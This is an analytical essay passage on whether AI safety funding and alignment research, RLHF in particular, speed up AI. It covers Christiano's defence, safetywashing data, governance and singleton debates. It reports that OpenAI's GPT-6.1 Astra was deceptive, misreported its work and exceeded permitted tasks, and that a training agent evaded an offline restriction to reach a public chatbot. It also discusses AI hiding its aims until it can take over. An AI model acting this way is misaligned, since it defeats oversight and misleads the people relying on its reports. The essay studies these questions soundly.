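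Governance has also grown quickly. Using a dataset one researcher assembled from public records, *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) puts governance grants at $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023, compared with $24.6 million for technical safety in 2023. Staff numbers have changed similarly. One estimate for 2022 had about 300 people working full time on technical AI safety and 100 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same researcher's estimates for 2025 were about 600 and 500. The count leaves out academics who don't call their work AI safety, as well as many Chinese groups, and probably includes too many people at institutes that study AI more broadly.

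Spending on society-wide resilience is harder to measure. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026. The foundation's programme on AI resilience covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, but also the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. At the start of November the foundation still hadn't published a list of the grants it was finalising in June, so outsiders couldn't tell how much was going to each of these areas.

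None of these figures separates work on rogue AI from work on other paths to catastrophe. Technical safety includes work to stop users from getting round a model's refusals, which protects against misuse. Security work may stop thieves from stealing a model. The non-technical count includes people who campaign to halt AI development because they fear a rogue superintelligence. The figures also leave out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, and most of that spending probably goes to technical work. Nobody seems to have counted how many people work on preventing coups or gradual disempowerment.

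The most suggestive evidence is the February 2026 poll in which most of the existential risk leaders who answered wanted more effort on human seizures of power. They seem to have thought this danger was neglected, but not necessarily because of attention to the rogue-machine scenario. The reason might equally be that the subject is newer, or that people disagree about what to do.

Work on the other paths may also depend on a single funder's judgement. The 13 funders on Manifund's list expect to give a combined $1.85 billion or so in 2026, though this counts some money twice, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half. If its staff misjudged which danger mattered most, smaller funders would struggle to make up the difference. But if its staff changed their minds, they could also redirect a great deal of money quickly.

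### Whether rogue machines need money of their own

Even complete accounts of spending wouldn't show that anyone was spending too much on guarding against rogue machines. Critics must also argue that the money would do more good elsewhere. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct such an argument from remarks in the press and call it the argument from human frailty. The argument is that AI can threaten humanity only if people are also careless, ignorant or malicious, and that we already have good reasons to guard against those failings. Preventing takeover by a superintelligence would therefore need few resources of its own.

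Swoboda and colleagues reply that the first step may not be true of every catastrophe. Researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results. A defender could say that combining the results without enough thought was careless. But if every mistake counts as human frailty, the argument's only conclusion is that we should avoid mistakes. We would still have to find out which mistakes would let a superintelligence escape, and that requires studying how it might escape.

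This reply seems right, but it doesn't show how much a funder should spend on takeover research. It would justify some spending even if most of the budget went to work on pandemics and coups.

### Loss of control on official lists

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have taken up loss of control, as Stix and colleagues describe, but generally as one danger among several. The European Union's code of practice names it as one of four specified systemic risks, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, includes it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must report. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would ask the Department of Energy to assess the likelihood of several kinds of AI incident, including loss of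 control.

The second *International AI Safety Report* groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control is one of its two kinds of malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic listed the danger from AI systems acting on their own first, followed by the use of AI for mass destruction, its use to seize power, economic disruption and indirect effects. He gave each of the other four its own section, and the order doesn't necessarily reflect their importance.

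Official concern about loss of control sometimes extends beyond rogue superintelligence. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which could apply to a chatbot that ignores a word limit. Some of the recommended precautions also protect against other dangers. Stix and colleagues want developers and users to give each system only the permissions its task requires, monitor it, and prepare emergency plans. These measures would also limit the damage from an ordinary software fault or a hacker who had taken over the system.

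These lists therefore give little support to the second complaint as it applies to pathogens and cyberattacks, because both appear alongside loss of control. The complaint is more plausible for coups, since only Amodei's list gives the seizure of power its own heading. But a company can't test its model for a future president's illegal orders, just as it can't test for gradual disempowerment. The rules might have left out coups for that reason, even if nobody had ever worried about a rogue machine.

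## Whether alignment research speeds up AI

Nielsen also complains that many of the people persuaded by the rogue-machine scenario go to work on technical alignment, because he thinks much of that work brings dangerous AI closer. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something about as bad, more likely, though he says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

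Alignment research could speed up AI in three ways. First, it can make models more useful, since people get more out of a system that does what they ask. Second, it can make models acceptable enough for companies to release. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users quickly taught it to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust, and few companies want to sell a product like that. Third, if the improved product sells well, it attracts investors, rivals and talented staff, who fund or build stronger models. Researchers use the term capability externality for progress in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety research. The term fits the first way best, because the other two work through the market, but all three could make superintelligence arrive sooner.

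Most of the argument has been about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

### How RLHF works

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on a web page. A model trained only this way may reply to a question with more questions, because web pages sometimes continue like that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

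The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, needs no comparisons, and some people think it would have been enough.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. (A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs.) OpenAI used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The scores are supposed to predict which of two answers, A or B, a contractor would prefer:

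Probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that the contractor chose A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty, −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the answer the contractor chose. The penalty is largest for confident mistakes. When A scores one point higher, it is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B.

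In the last step, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores. The reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and an assistant that pursued its scores without limit would learn to exploit its errors. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the imitation stage:

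Reward = *r*(answer) − *β* × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely as before, its score drops by about 2.3*β*.

Nothing in these formulas refers to safety. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, even when a request might be harmful, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

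### The small model that people preferred

Ouyang and colleagues trained a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, or weights, and their contractors preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 was given some well-chosen examples in the prompt.

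Some of the improvements were clearly about safety. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it didn't significantly improve on two tests of bias.

These models are long obsolete, but the result is still the clearest illustration of the first route. GPT-3, the large model, could already do many of the same tasks if users worded their requests carefully. RLHF made that care unnecessary with the small model, but didn't give it more knowledge than GPT-3 had. On some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, RLHF made performance worse, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They largely removed it by mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training.

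Whether RLHF increased capability depends on what "capability" means. It added little to what an expert who knew how to prompt the model could do with it, but it made the model much more useful to everyone else. Companies that want customers care mostly about this second group.

### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI. About two months after ChatGPT's release, he explained in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) why he still thought the work had been worthwhile.

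He believes the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to judge a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it on those judgements. He expects simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it can do irreversible damage. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought the approach would fail because human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they had no interest in its deeper problems. He worked on RLHF to show that the basic method was practical, so that people would start on the problems it leaves unsolved.

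He thinks this had several benefits. It is hard to persuade anyone to fix a speculative flaw in a method nobody has built, and researchers learn more about a method's failures by studying a working system than by arguing about an imaginary one. More ambitious proposals also use the same components. In debate, for example, AI systems argue with one another to help a human judge, and the training still relies on expensive human feedback. The work also taught safety researchers how to get a complicated idea to run, a skill they would need for any later proposal.

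Against these benefits he sets the charge that RLHF made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities. His replies are of quite different kinds:

- RLHF mattered little commercially at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well and developers had cruder ways to fix obvious problems.
- As RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody else would develop it.
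- Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to progress should usually be small too.
- Holding back useful methods would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be more abrupt once they noticed. He thinks this would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

The last reply depends on his view that researchers will do most of the effective safety work when they have systems close to the dangerous level. If so, an extra year in 2018 was worth much less than an extra year near that point will be. He would also rather see the first transformative system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since a field that has already spent heavily has less room for a sudden jump.

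He also thinks it is generally unwise to slow AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

Other critics worry that RLHF hides problems by training away their symptoms. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that companies facing a visible problem would have found some other patch. He takes more seriously the objection that the whole approach can't work, because if it were right, most of the benefits he claims would disappear. He doesn't accept it, and says existing arguments about deceptive AI can't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

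In a footnote written much later, he guesses "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He also denies that every improvement to RLHF counts as alignment research, and says each project should have its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

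InstructGPT provides some evidence about his first reply. Contractors preferred its answers to those of a model trained only by imitation about 73% of the time, and to those of unmodified GPT-3 85% of the time. Imitation seems to have provided a good part of the improvement, but the remaining difference is large enough that "nearly as well" is generous.

### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

The first reply to Christiano's essay came from someone he calls Oliver, who was baffled that anyone could call RLHF commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. Oliver thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to it. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

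Christiano thought other differences mattered more. ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that the public could easily try, whereas OpenAI had offered GPT-3 mainly to software developers. It came as a shock because most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He argued that this shock would have happened anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He had also seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained by imitation and a similar one trained with RLHF, which suggested that RLHF brought only a modest improvement.

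The critic later offered a counterexample: Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which was notorious for hostile replies to users and which he thought was commercially unviable. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation, without RLHF. If so, RLHF might have made it viable. Another reader pointed out that average scores on polite test questions are a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave when thousands of people are trying to provoke it. That is a good objection to Christiano's comparisons, although the Bing example depends on the guess about its training.

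They also disagreed about whether others would have built something similar. Christiano believed that John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI made ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too, so he might have dropped the idea if people had convinced him that it would speed up AI. Better evidence would be a team with no ties to the safety community that was developing the method independently, and the critic knew of none. (He set aside Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI.)

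Christiano and the critic disagreed about the $10 billion less than it first seemed. Christiano had objected that if every important event in AI got that much credit, the credit would add up to many times the total. He then noticed a flaw in this reasoning, which is that independent influences on investment add up by variance rather than directly. If annual investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². After the critic explained that his estimate of total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano was happy to accept that ChatGPT had added 2% to 5%.

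They still disagreed about how much the money sped up AI. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought this money would go more directly into building general AI than most investment does, and that it had drawn large, less careful companies into the race.

Both ranges are for the release of ChatGPT as a whole, and neither is a measurement. The nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment after ChatGPT's release makes the critic's $10 billion look reasonable, but it doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the chat window or the strength of the underlying model.

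Christiano thought the best case that the safety community had done harm was that people worried about AI had helped to train large language models in the first place. This concession matters more for Nielsen's argument than for the dispute about RLHF, because it concerns the third route, talent. On this view, concern about rogue machines sped up AI by bringing capable people into the companies, whatever they worked on once they arrived.

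### What the lost weeks might cost

Invented figures can illustrate how much depends on these estimates. Suppose that RLHF reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe from loss of control by 0.6 percentage points, from the contest essay's 6% to 5.4%. Suppose also that the total risk rises by 0.05 points for each week sooner that superintelligence arrives, because governments and researchers have less time to prepare.

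| Acceleration due to RLHF | Cost in percentage points | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week (Christiano's low figure, all credited to RLHF) | 0.05 | Falls by 0.55 |
| 4 weeks (his high figure, all credited to RLHF) | 0.20 | Falls by 0.40 |
| 16 weeks (the critic's high figure, all credited to RLHF) | 0.80 | Rises by 0.20 |
| 8 weeks (the critic's high figure, half credited to RLHF) | 0.40 | Falls by 0.20 |

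The break-even point is 12 weeks. By the critic's highest estimate, RLHF was harmful if it deserves all the credit for ChatGPT, but not if it deserves half. He thought it deserved at least half.

The table also reduces the cost but not the benefit. If we reduce the cost because others would have developed RLHF anyway, we should reduce the benefit for the same reason. Suppose early work on RLHF deserves credit for only half of the safety gain, or 0.3 points. The break-even point then drops to six weeks, so eight weeks of acceleration once again does more harm than good. Christiano can reply that the main benefit was an early start on harder problems, but nobody knows how much that start was worth.

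How much a week of delay reduces the risk is even less certain. At 0.05 percentage points per week, a year of delay would reduce it by 2.6 points, which is a lot if the total risk is 12%. But a year would help very little if governments did nothing with it. The effect may also depend on when the weeks are lost. If Christiano is right that early acceleration leads to slower progress later, 16 weeks lost in 2023 might amount to only four by the time superintelligence arrives, and the added risk would fall from 0.8 points to 0.2.

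### Safety that companies would buy anyway

Nielsen read this exchange, and Christiano did not convince him. His own argument relies less on RLHF's exact effect than on a general pattern he calls market-supplied safety, which is safety work that companies fund because it makes their products sell. His example of how well this can work is airlines, where deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Nielsen asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what one change he would make if he could do anything. The official said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer but which passengers hate.

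Markets supply safety well when customers feel the harm quickly and know what caused it, as with airliner crashes. They do worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. A chatbot that insults its users causes the first kind of harm, but a model whose deep knowledge of biology later helps somebody else's system design a pathogen is closer to asbestos.

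Nielsen believes that nearly all technical alignment work at the leading companies also serves their business. He argues that it keeps customers, journalists and governments content, so the companies can release stronger models. Adoption grows, the companies hire more alignment researchers, many of whom believe that loss of control is the main danger, and the cycle repeats. He accepts that this work reduces some risks, but he objects that it shortens the time left to make the outside world safer and does nothing to help with that task.

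One weakness of this argument is that its two halves are in tension. If the market will always pay somebody to do alignment work, a researcher who declines the job will be replaced, and progress will continue at almost the same speed. Her work then adds little safety, as Nielsen says, but also little acceleration. Nielsen can blame alignment work as a whole for speeding up AI, but it is harder to blame individual researchers.

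The argument is stronger when applied to researchers who are ahead of the market. Nobody was selling RLHF in 2017, when most of the researchers Christiano talked to thought it impractical. Because no one else is about to do such work, it can speed up AI, but it can also provide safety that the market wouldn't have supplied for years. Knowing whether a project would soon attract commercial funding therefore helps in judging how much difference it makes, but not much in judging whether it does more good than harm.

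### Whether understanding a model makes it stronger

People who think loss of control is the main danger sometimes make the same complaint as Nielsen. Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that most research that helps people point an AI system at a goal probably also helps them make it more capable.

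He expects researchers who look inside a neural network to find an "incredible mess" of coincidences and improvised tricks, because that is what people usually find when they examine a complicated system that nobody designed in detail. Researchers would have to untangle the mess to aim the system properly, but untangling it would also make the system waste less effort and make fewer mistakes. He guesses that the flaws holding back performance will be easier to spot than the flaws in the system's goals, so the first big gains in capability will come before the first big gains in alignment, and alignment would then always lag behind.

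This would apply even to interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, which many people regard as one of the purest kinds of safety research. It would also apply to the hope that AI systems will do alignment research themselves. Soares expects them to be able to help with capabilities long before they can help with alignment. An automated researcher that can plan, run and interpret a training experiment can do so whether the aim is a more honest model or a more powerful one.

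Soares presents these claims as predictions and gives no example of an interpretability finding that led to a stronger model. His analogy with untidy computer code may also mislead, because developers have made networks much more capable without understanding them, by training larger ones on more data. He expects this to remain the fastest method. If he is right, a little extra understanding might help alignment more than capability, because alignment has no similar method that works without understanding.

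A reader of his essay objected from the opposite direction, using the Wright brothers as an example. The reader said the brothers first spent a long time improving their gliders and gathering their own aerodynamic data, because much of the published data was wrong. They then solved steering quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on. This differs from the account people sometimes give, that the brothers succeeded because they solved steering before adding an engine. If AI is similar, some progress in capability has to come before alignment. That supports Christiano's belief that the most useful safety work happens late, but the analogy is limited because people can build another aircraft after a crash, and they might not be able to try again after losing control of a superintelligence.

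### What safety tests measure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used data to study a related question. They define safetywashing as presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than a system's other qualities. For instance, a company might train a larger model and announce that its "safety score" has risen.

They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score came from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that best separates strong models from weak ones, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, 0% means unrelated rankings, and a negative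 figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| What the test is about | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | 62% and 79% (two tests) |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Questions used in research on scalable oversight | 78% and 89% (two tests) |
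| Bias | −37% to 33% (three tests) |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals | −43% to −28% (three tests) |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −88% to −81% (three tests) |

About half of the safety tests in the study mostly tracked general capability, though small changes in a test's method could make a large difference to how closely it did so. One common measure of how well a model judges its own uncertainty had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had only 20.1%, because the first also scores a model on whether its answers are right.

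These results fit Nielsen's suspicion that much of what companies call alignment is ordinary product improvement, but they don't show that alignment research speeds up AI. The correlations mean that more capable models tend to get better safety scores, whereas Nielsen and Soares claim that safety work makes models more capable.

The study does suggest how safety research could advance capabilities. A researcher who has to raise a score that tracks capability can do so by making the model more capable, and nobody will object because the work is labeled as safety. Ren and colleagues think this has happened with scalable oversight. They say that many of its methods are repackaged ways of getting better answers to difficult questions, and that some people now use the term for work on improving mathematical performance. They also mention self-serving reasons for using the safety label, such as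 a company wanting to look responsible or a scientist wanting a grant.

As they point out, a low correlation doesn't make a test good. The models are also more than two years old now, and some of these relationships may have changed, because developers have since worked hard on problems such as jailbreaks.

### Which kinds of work feed capability

So it makes little sense to ask whether alignment research as a whole speeds up AI. The answers below are rough judgements from the evidence so far. They cover capability and commercial value separately because some work affects only one.

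| Kind of work | Does it make the model more capable or useful? | Does it help companies release or sell the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences, including RLHF | Much more useful | Yes, a great deal |
| Scalable oversight | Probably, because better feedback also trains better models | Yes, especially once people can't check the work themselves |
| Interpretability | Perhaps later, if Soares is right | A little |
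| Resistance to jailbreaks | Hardly at all | Yes, by preventing scandals and misuse |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | No, and it may remove useful knowledge too | Somewhat, by reassuring governments |
| Tests for deception and unauthorised actions | Not by themselves | It depends on the result |

*Safetywashing* can't settle Nielsen's question, as work on jailbreak resistance shows. This work counts as real safety research by the standard of Ren and colleagues, because a more capable model isn't automatically better at resisting jailbreaks. But it still speeds up AI by the second route, since a bank may refuse to buy a chatbot that any customer can talk into abusive replies. Almost any work that makes a system safer to use will make somebody more willing to use it, so a rule against all work with this effect would forbid nearly everything that reduces the danger from existing systems.

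### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI provided an unusually public example of the second route. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company cancelled the model's planned October release in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking back.

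Although OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less prone to "model laziness". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* describes this as a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. This trade-off is a more serious version of the alignment tax of 2022, and it resembles MIRI's warning that an agent's persistence makes it both useful and dangerous.

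Better alignment can bring forward a release that poor alignment would delay. If OpenAI had known how to keep a persistent agent within its instructions, it could presumably have released the model in October. The delay is better evidence for Nielsen's argument than the dispute over ChatGPT is, because OpenAI itself gave alignment as the reason.

But delaying a product is different from delaying the technology. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. The company kept what it had learned, though it lost some months of sales and perhaps some of the investment those sales would have attracted.

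Another incident that month affected development more directly. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline got around a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. The agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reports that monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI ended the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. A better method of control might have kept that work going.

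Alignment researchers can also slow AI down. Without tests for deception and unauthorised actions, OpenAI might not have known about the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra until customers had it. The monitoring that caught the other agent led to the halt in training. Someone who wanted to delay AI could support research that finds problems and oppose research that fixes them, but the two are hard to separate. Developers can use a good test for deception to learn what to fix and to check whether the next version is ready to sell.

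It is also unclear how much the test results influenced OpenAI's decision not to release the model. The company was facing a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general, who wanted a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. The Hugging Face attack had happened only two months earlier. With less outside pressure, OpenAI might have released the model despite the same test results. One company's caution also may not slow the others. On the day news of the cancellation broke, Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5.

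## Whether alignment is the goal or one part of it

After Nielsen criticised alignment research in April 2025, several readers asked whether he wanted rogue superintelligences. He replied in a postscript that June that he didn't. He thinks humanity needs aligned systems, but only as a means to the goal of making superintelligence safe for humanity. He says people who treat alignment as the whole task commit an "AI control fallacy", because they assume that anyone who controls a superintelligence is also safe from it.

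### Strong arms and fast swimmers

Nielsen gives the example of a good swimmer with weak arms who wants to make the Olympic team. She works on strengthening her arms, and at first this helps her swim faster. But if she pursues arm strength for its own sake, it eventually gets in the way. In a footnote, he imagines someone paying her enormous sums to do bicep curls, which is roughly how he sees the effect of AI companies' salaries on safety research.

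It is easy to agree that alignment isn't enough by itself. The further claim that too much alignment research does damage depends on whether that research speeds up AI, and the evidence on that is mixed. Even if alignment is only a means to a larger goal, it can be urgent enough to come before other work towards that goal.

Nielsen also thinks safety is a property of a system in a particular environment, so nobody can make a superintelligence safe by working on the superintelligence alone. A model that can design viruses would be much less dangerous in a world where buildings filter their air and every DNA supplier checks its orders. He adds that there may be few or no environments in which superintelligence is safe, depending on which destructive technologies can be discovered. If there are none, external alignment would fail too, and the only safe course would be not to build superintelligence.

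Nielsen uses "external alignment" to mean more than governance. When he raises the subject with alignment researchers, they usually agree that somebody should work on policy. He answers that "the structure of reality is not legislated". A law can require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, for example, but somebody has to invent a screening method that works and customers will accept. One promising method uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. A supplier could then check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without learning the customer's design.

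Nielsen's historical example is the Pugwash conferences on nuclear safety. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Nazi Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb, and he helped found the conferences in the 1950s. They changed relations between the nuclear states rather than the weapons themselves, and Nielsen credits them with helping to make the nuclear treaties possible.

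Nielsen bases his recommendations on a claim about where the next researcher or dollar would do the most good. He argues that companies will pay for the alignment work their products need, so an extra person almost always does more good elsewhere. His test is whether a job makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity in the rest of society, especially in governance and defence. Work on a pause, a slowdown or new institutions passes this test, but alignment work mostly doesn't. He admits that he doesn't see a complete path to safety. He also struggles with the fact that defensive work increasingly relies on AI, so the people doing it strengthen the companies as well.

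### If one system comes to dominate

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at the Astera Institute, objected that alignment could be the goal after all if superintelligence leads to a singleton. A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, strong enough to prevent rivals. Treaties, police and DNA screening would continue only as long as it allowed them to, so our fate would depend on what it wanted.

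Nielsen answers that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal that plenty of other people will work on. He thinks the focus on alignment has made a singleton less likely but also brought it closer in time, and he calls the issue "genuinely very complicated". He doesn't explain how it could do both. Perhaps well-behaved products drew so many companies into the race that superintelligence will come sooner, but several companies will build it at once.

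If Byrnes is right about the singleton, everything else depends on alignment, whether or not we call it "subsidiary". Nielsen's claim that the market will supply enough alignment matters more than the label, and it conflicts with his own view that markets struggle to prevent harm that is slow to appear. A system that hid its aims until it could dominate the world would behave well for years, then harm everyone at once, and nobody would be left to switch to a competitor.

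Companies pay to find some hidden faults. OpenAI lost a planned release when tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive, so it has a commercial reason to study such deception. It has much less reason to look for aims that wouldn't show up in any test or affect any customer before the system had escaped. Research on those aims is alignment work, but by Nielsen's standard it is also safety work that the market undersupplies, so his advice rules out less alignment research than it first seems to.

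Byrnes' objection also leaves open whose aims the singleton should have. A perfectly aligned one could still serve a dictator. Who chooses its aims would depend on laws, companies and governments that existed before it, so external alignment would still matter.

### Whether an aligned superintelligence could protect everyone

Some readers of Nielsen's essay thought he had missed the best reason for putting alignment first. They argued that human defences such as screening, vaccines and inspections are imperfect and can only delay disaster. An aligned superintelligence, if anyone could build one, might protect people far more reliably than human institutions, and indefinitely.

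If human defences never improve, they will probably only delay a catastrophe. Suppose they have a 2% chance of failing fatally in any decade. The chance of getting through the next 500 years would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. But if the risk starts at 2% and halves every decade, the chance that they ever fail stays below 4%. People could lower the risk by using the time they have to make each new danger easier to handle than the last.

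Nielsen expects something like this second picture, at least if things go well. He restates the alignment problem as how a civilisation can keep supplying enough safety to flourish while preserving humane values, and says it would have to solve this problem over and over. Even machines that had replaced humanity would have to worry about their own successors. Supporters of a singleton could reply that a sufficiently capable guardian would handle its successors too, but nobody can check that in advance.

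Another reader made the more modest proposal of aligning superintelligence with a principle such as not developing technologies faster than human institutions can cope with them. People have often foreseen dangers early. Physicists thought of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone discovered fission, and biologists have already warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. A superintelligence should be better than we are at foreseeing such dangers.

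The history of the hydrogen bomb gives some support to both sides. In 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. But in 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo test expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they thought one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. Nielsen uses the test as an example of a deadly possibility that outstanding scientists failed to anticipate. A superintelligence might make fewer such mistakes, though it would also investigate much stranger things.

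One system's foresight also doesn't restrain another system. To give lasting protection, an aligned superintelligence would have to stop everyone else, including governments with armies, from building a dangerous one. Somebody would have to direct it, or at least choose its instructions. If that were the US government, China would have reason to see the project as an attempt at conquest, and the US would have reason to see a Chinese project the same way. If the system followed some ideal of human values rather than any government's orders, every government would have to accept that a machine might overrule it.

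Readers who discussed this problem suggested several compromises. The system could preserve existing institutions and act only against threats to everyone's survival. Or a few countries could agree to build it together, with the United Nations sending observers and having a say in the rules. Rivals would have to accept less under these compromises, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a threat to survival. Rivals would also have to believe that the system's published instructions were the real ones, and nobody can yet verify that by looking inside a neural network.

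An aligned superintelligence might well remove the danger from pathogens and war once it was in charge. But the danger of war could be greatest just before then, while rivals could still gain by attacking. A state that didn't believe the superintelligence would remove these dangers might attack before the system was ready. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, considers a future in which states keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

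Nielsen replies similarly that unless one organisation rises to "totalitarian dominance", other parties will also build superintelligences, and some of their aims will conflict. Aligning each system with its owner would then give every side more capable help but not resolve the conflicts between them.

### Control and the choice of plan

One reader agreed with Nielsen that whether people can control superintelligence doesn't settle whether it is dangerous, but argued that it does settle what to do about the danger. If control is possible, companies and countries should coordinate how they develop superintelligence. If it isn't, coordinated development would only involve everyone in the same disaster, and people would do better to pause, try to make the first system benevolent from the start, or prepare to live alongside machines they don't direct.

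This seems right, and it is a problem for Nielsen, who says that control isn't fundamental to whether the risk exists or to how to avert it. His best defence is that nobody knows yet whether control is possible. Until somebody does, there is reason to want the ability to stop and stronger institutions, whether or not control turns out to be possible.

MIRI's history also shows that identifying the main danger doesn't by itself determine the best plan. Fear of loss of control still motivates the institute's work, but since 2023 it has moved from technical research towards policy and public communication. Barnett and Scher think understanding AI well enough to proceed safely could take decades. So MIRI and Nielsen disagree about which danger is central, but both would tell many young researchers to work on something other than alignment.

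### The competing programmes

People who want more than technical alignment have proposed several programmes, some of which overlap.

| Programme | What people would do | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Change AI systems so that they do what developers or users intend | It doesn't stop people with bad intentions |
| Halt (MIRI) | Build the means to monitor and restrict advanced AI everywhere, then stop | Rival states must agree, and the enforcers gain power |
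| Differential technological development (Bostrom) | Slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones | The same discovery can be both |
| d/acc (Vitalik Buterin) | Speed up defensive technology that also spreads power widely | Some attacks may be cheaper than any defence |
| Coceleration (Nielsen) | Increase safety along with capability, perhaps by taxing dangerous AI | Nobody has worked out the details |
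| Stronger institutions | Improve laws, liability and inspection | Institutions change slowly |

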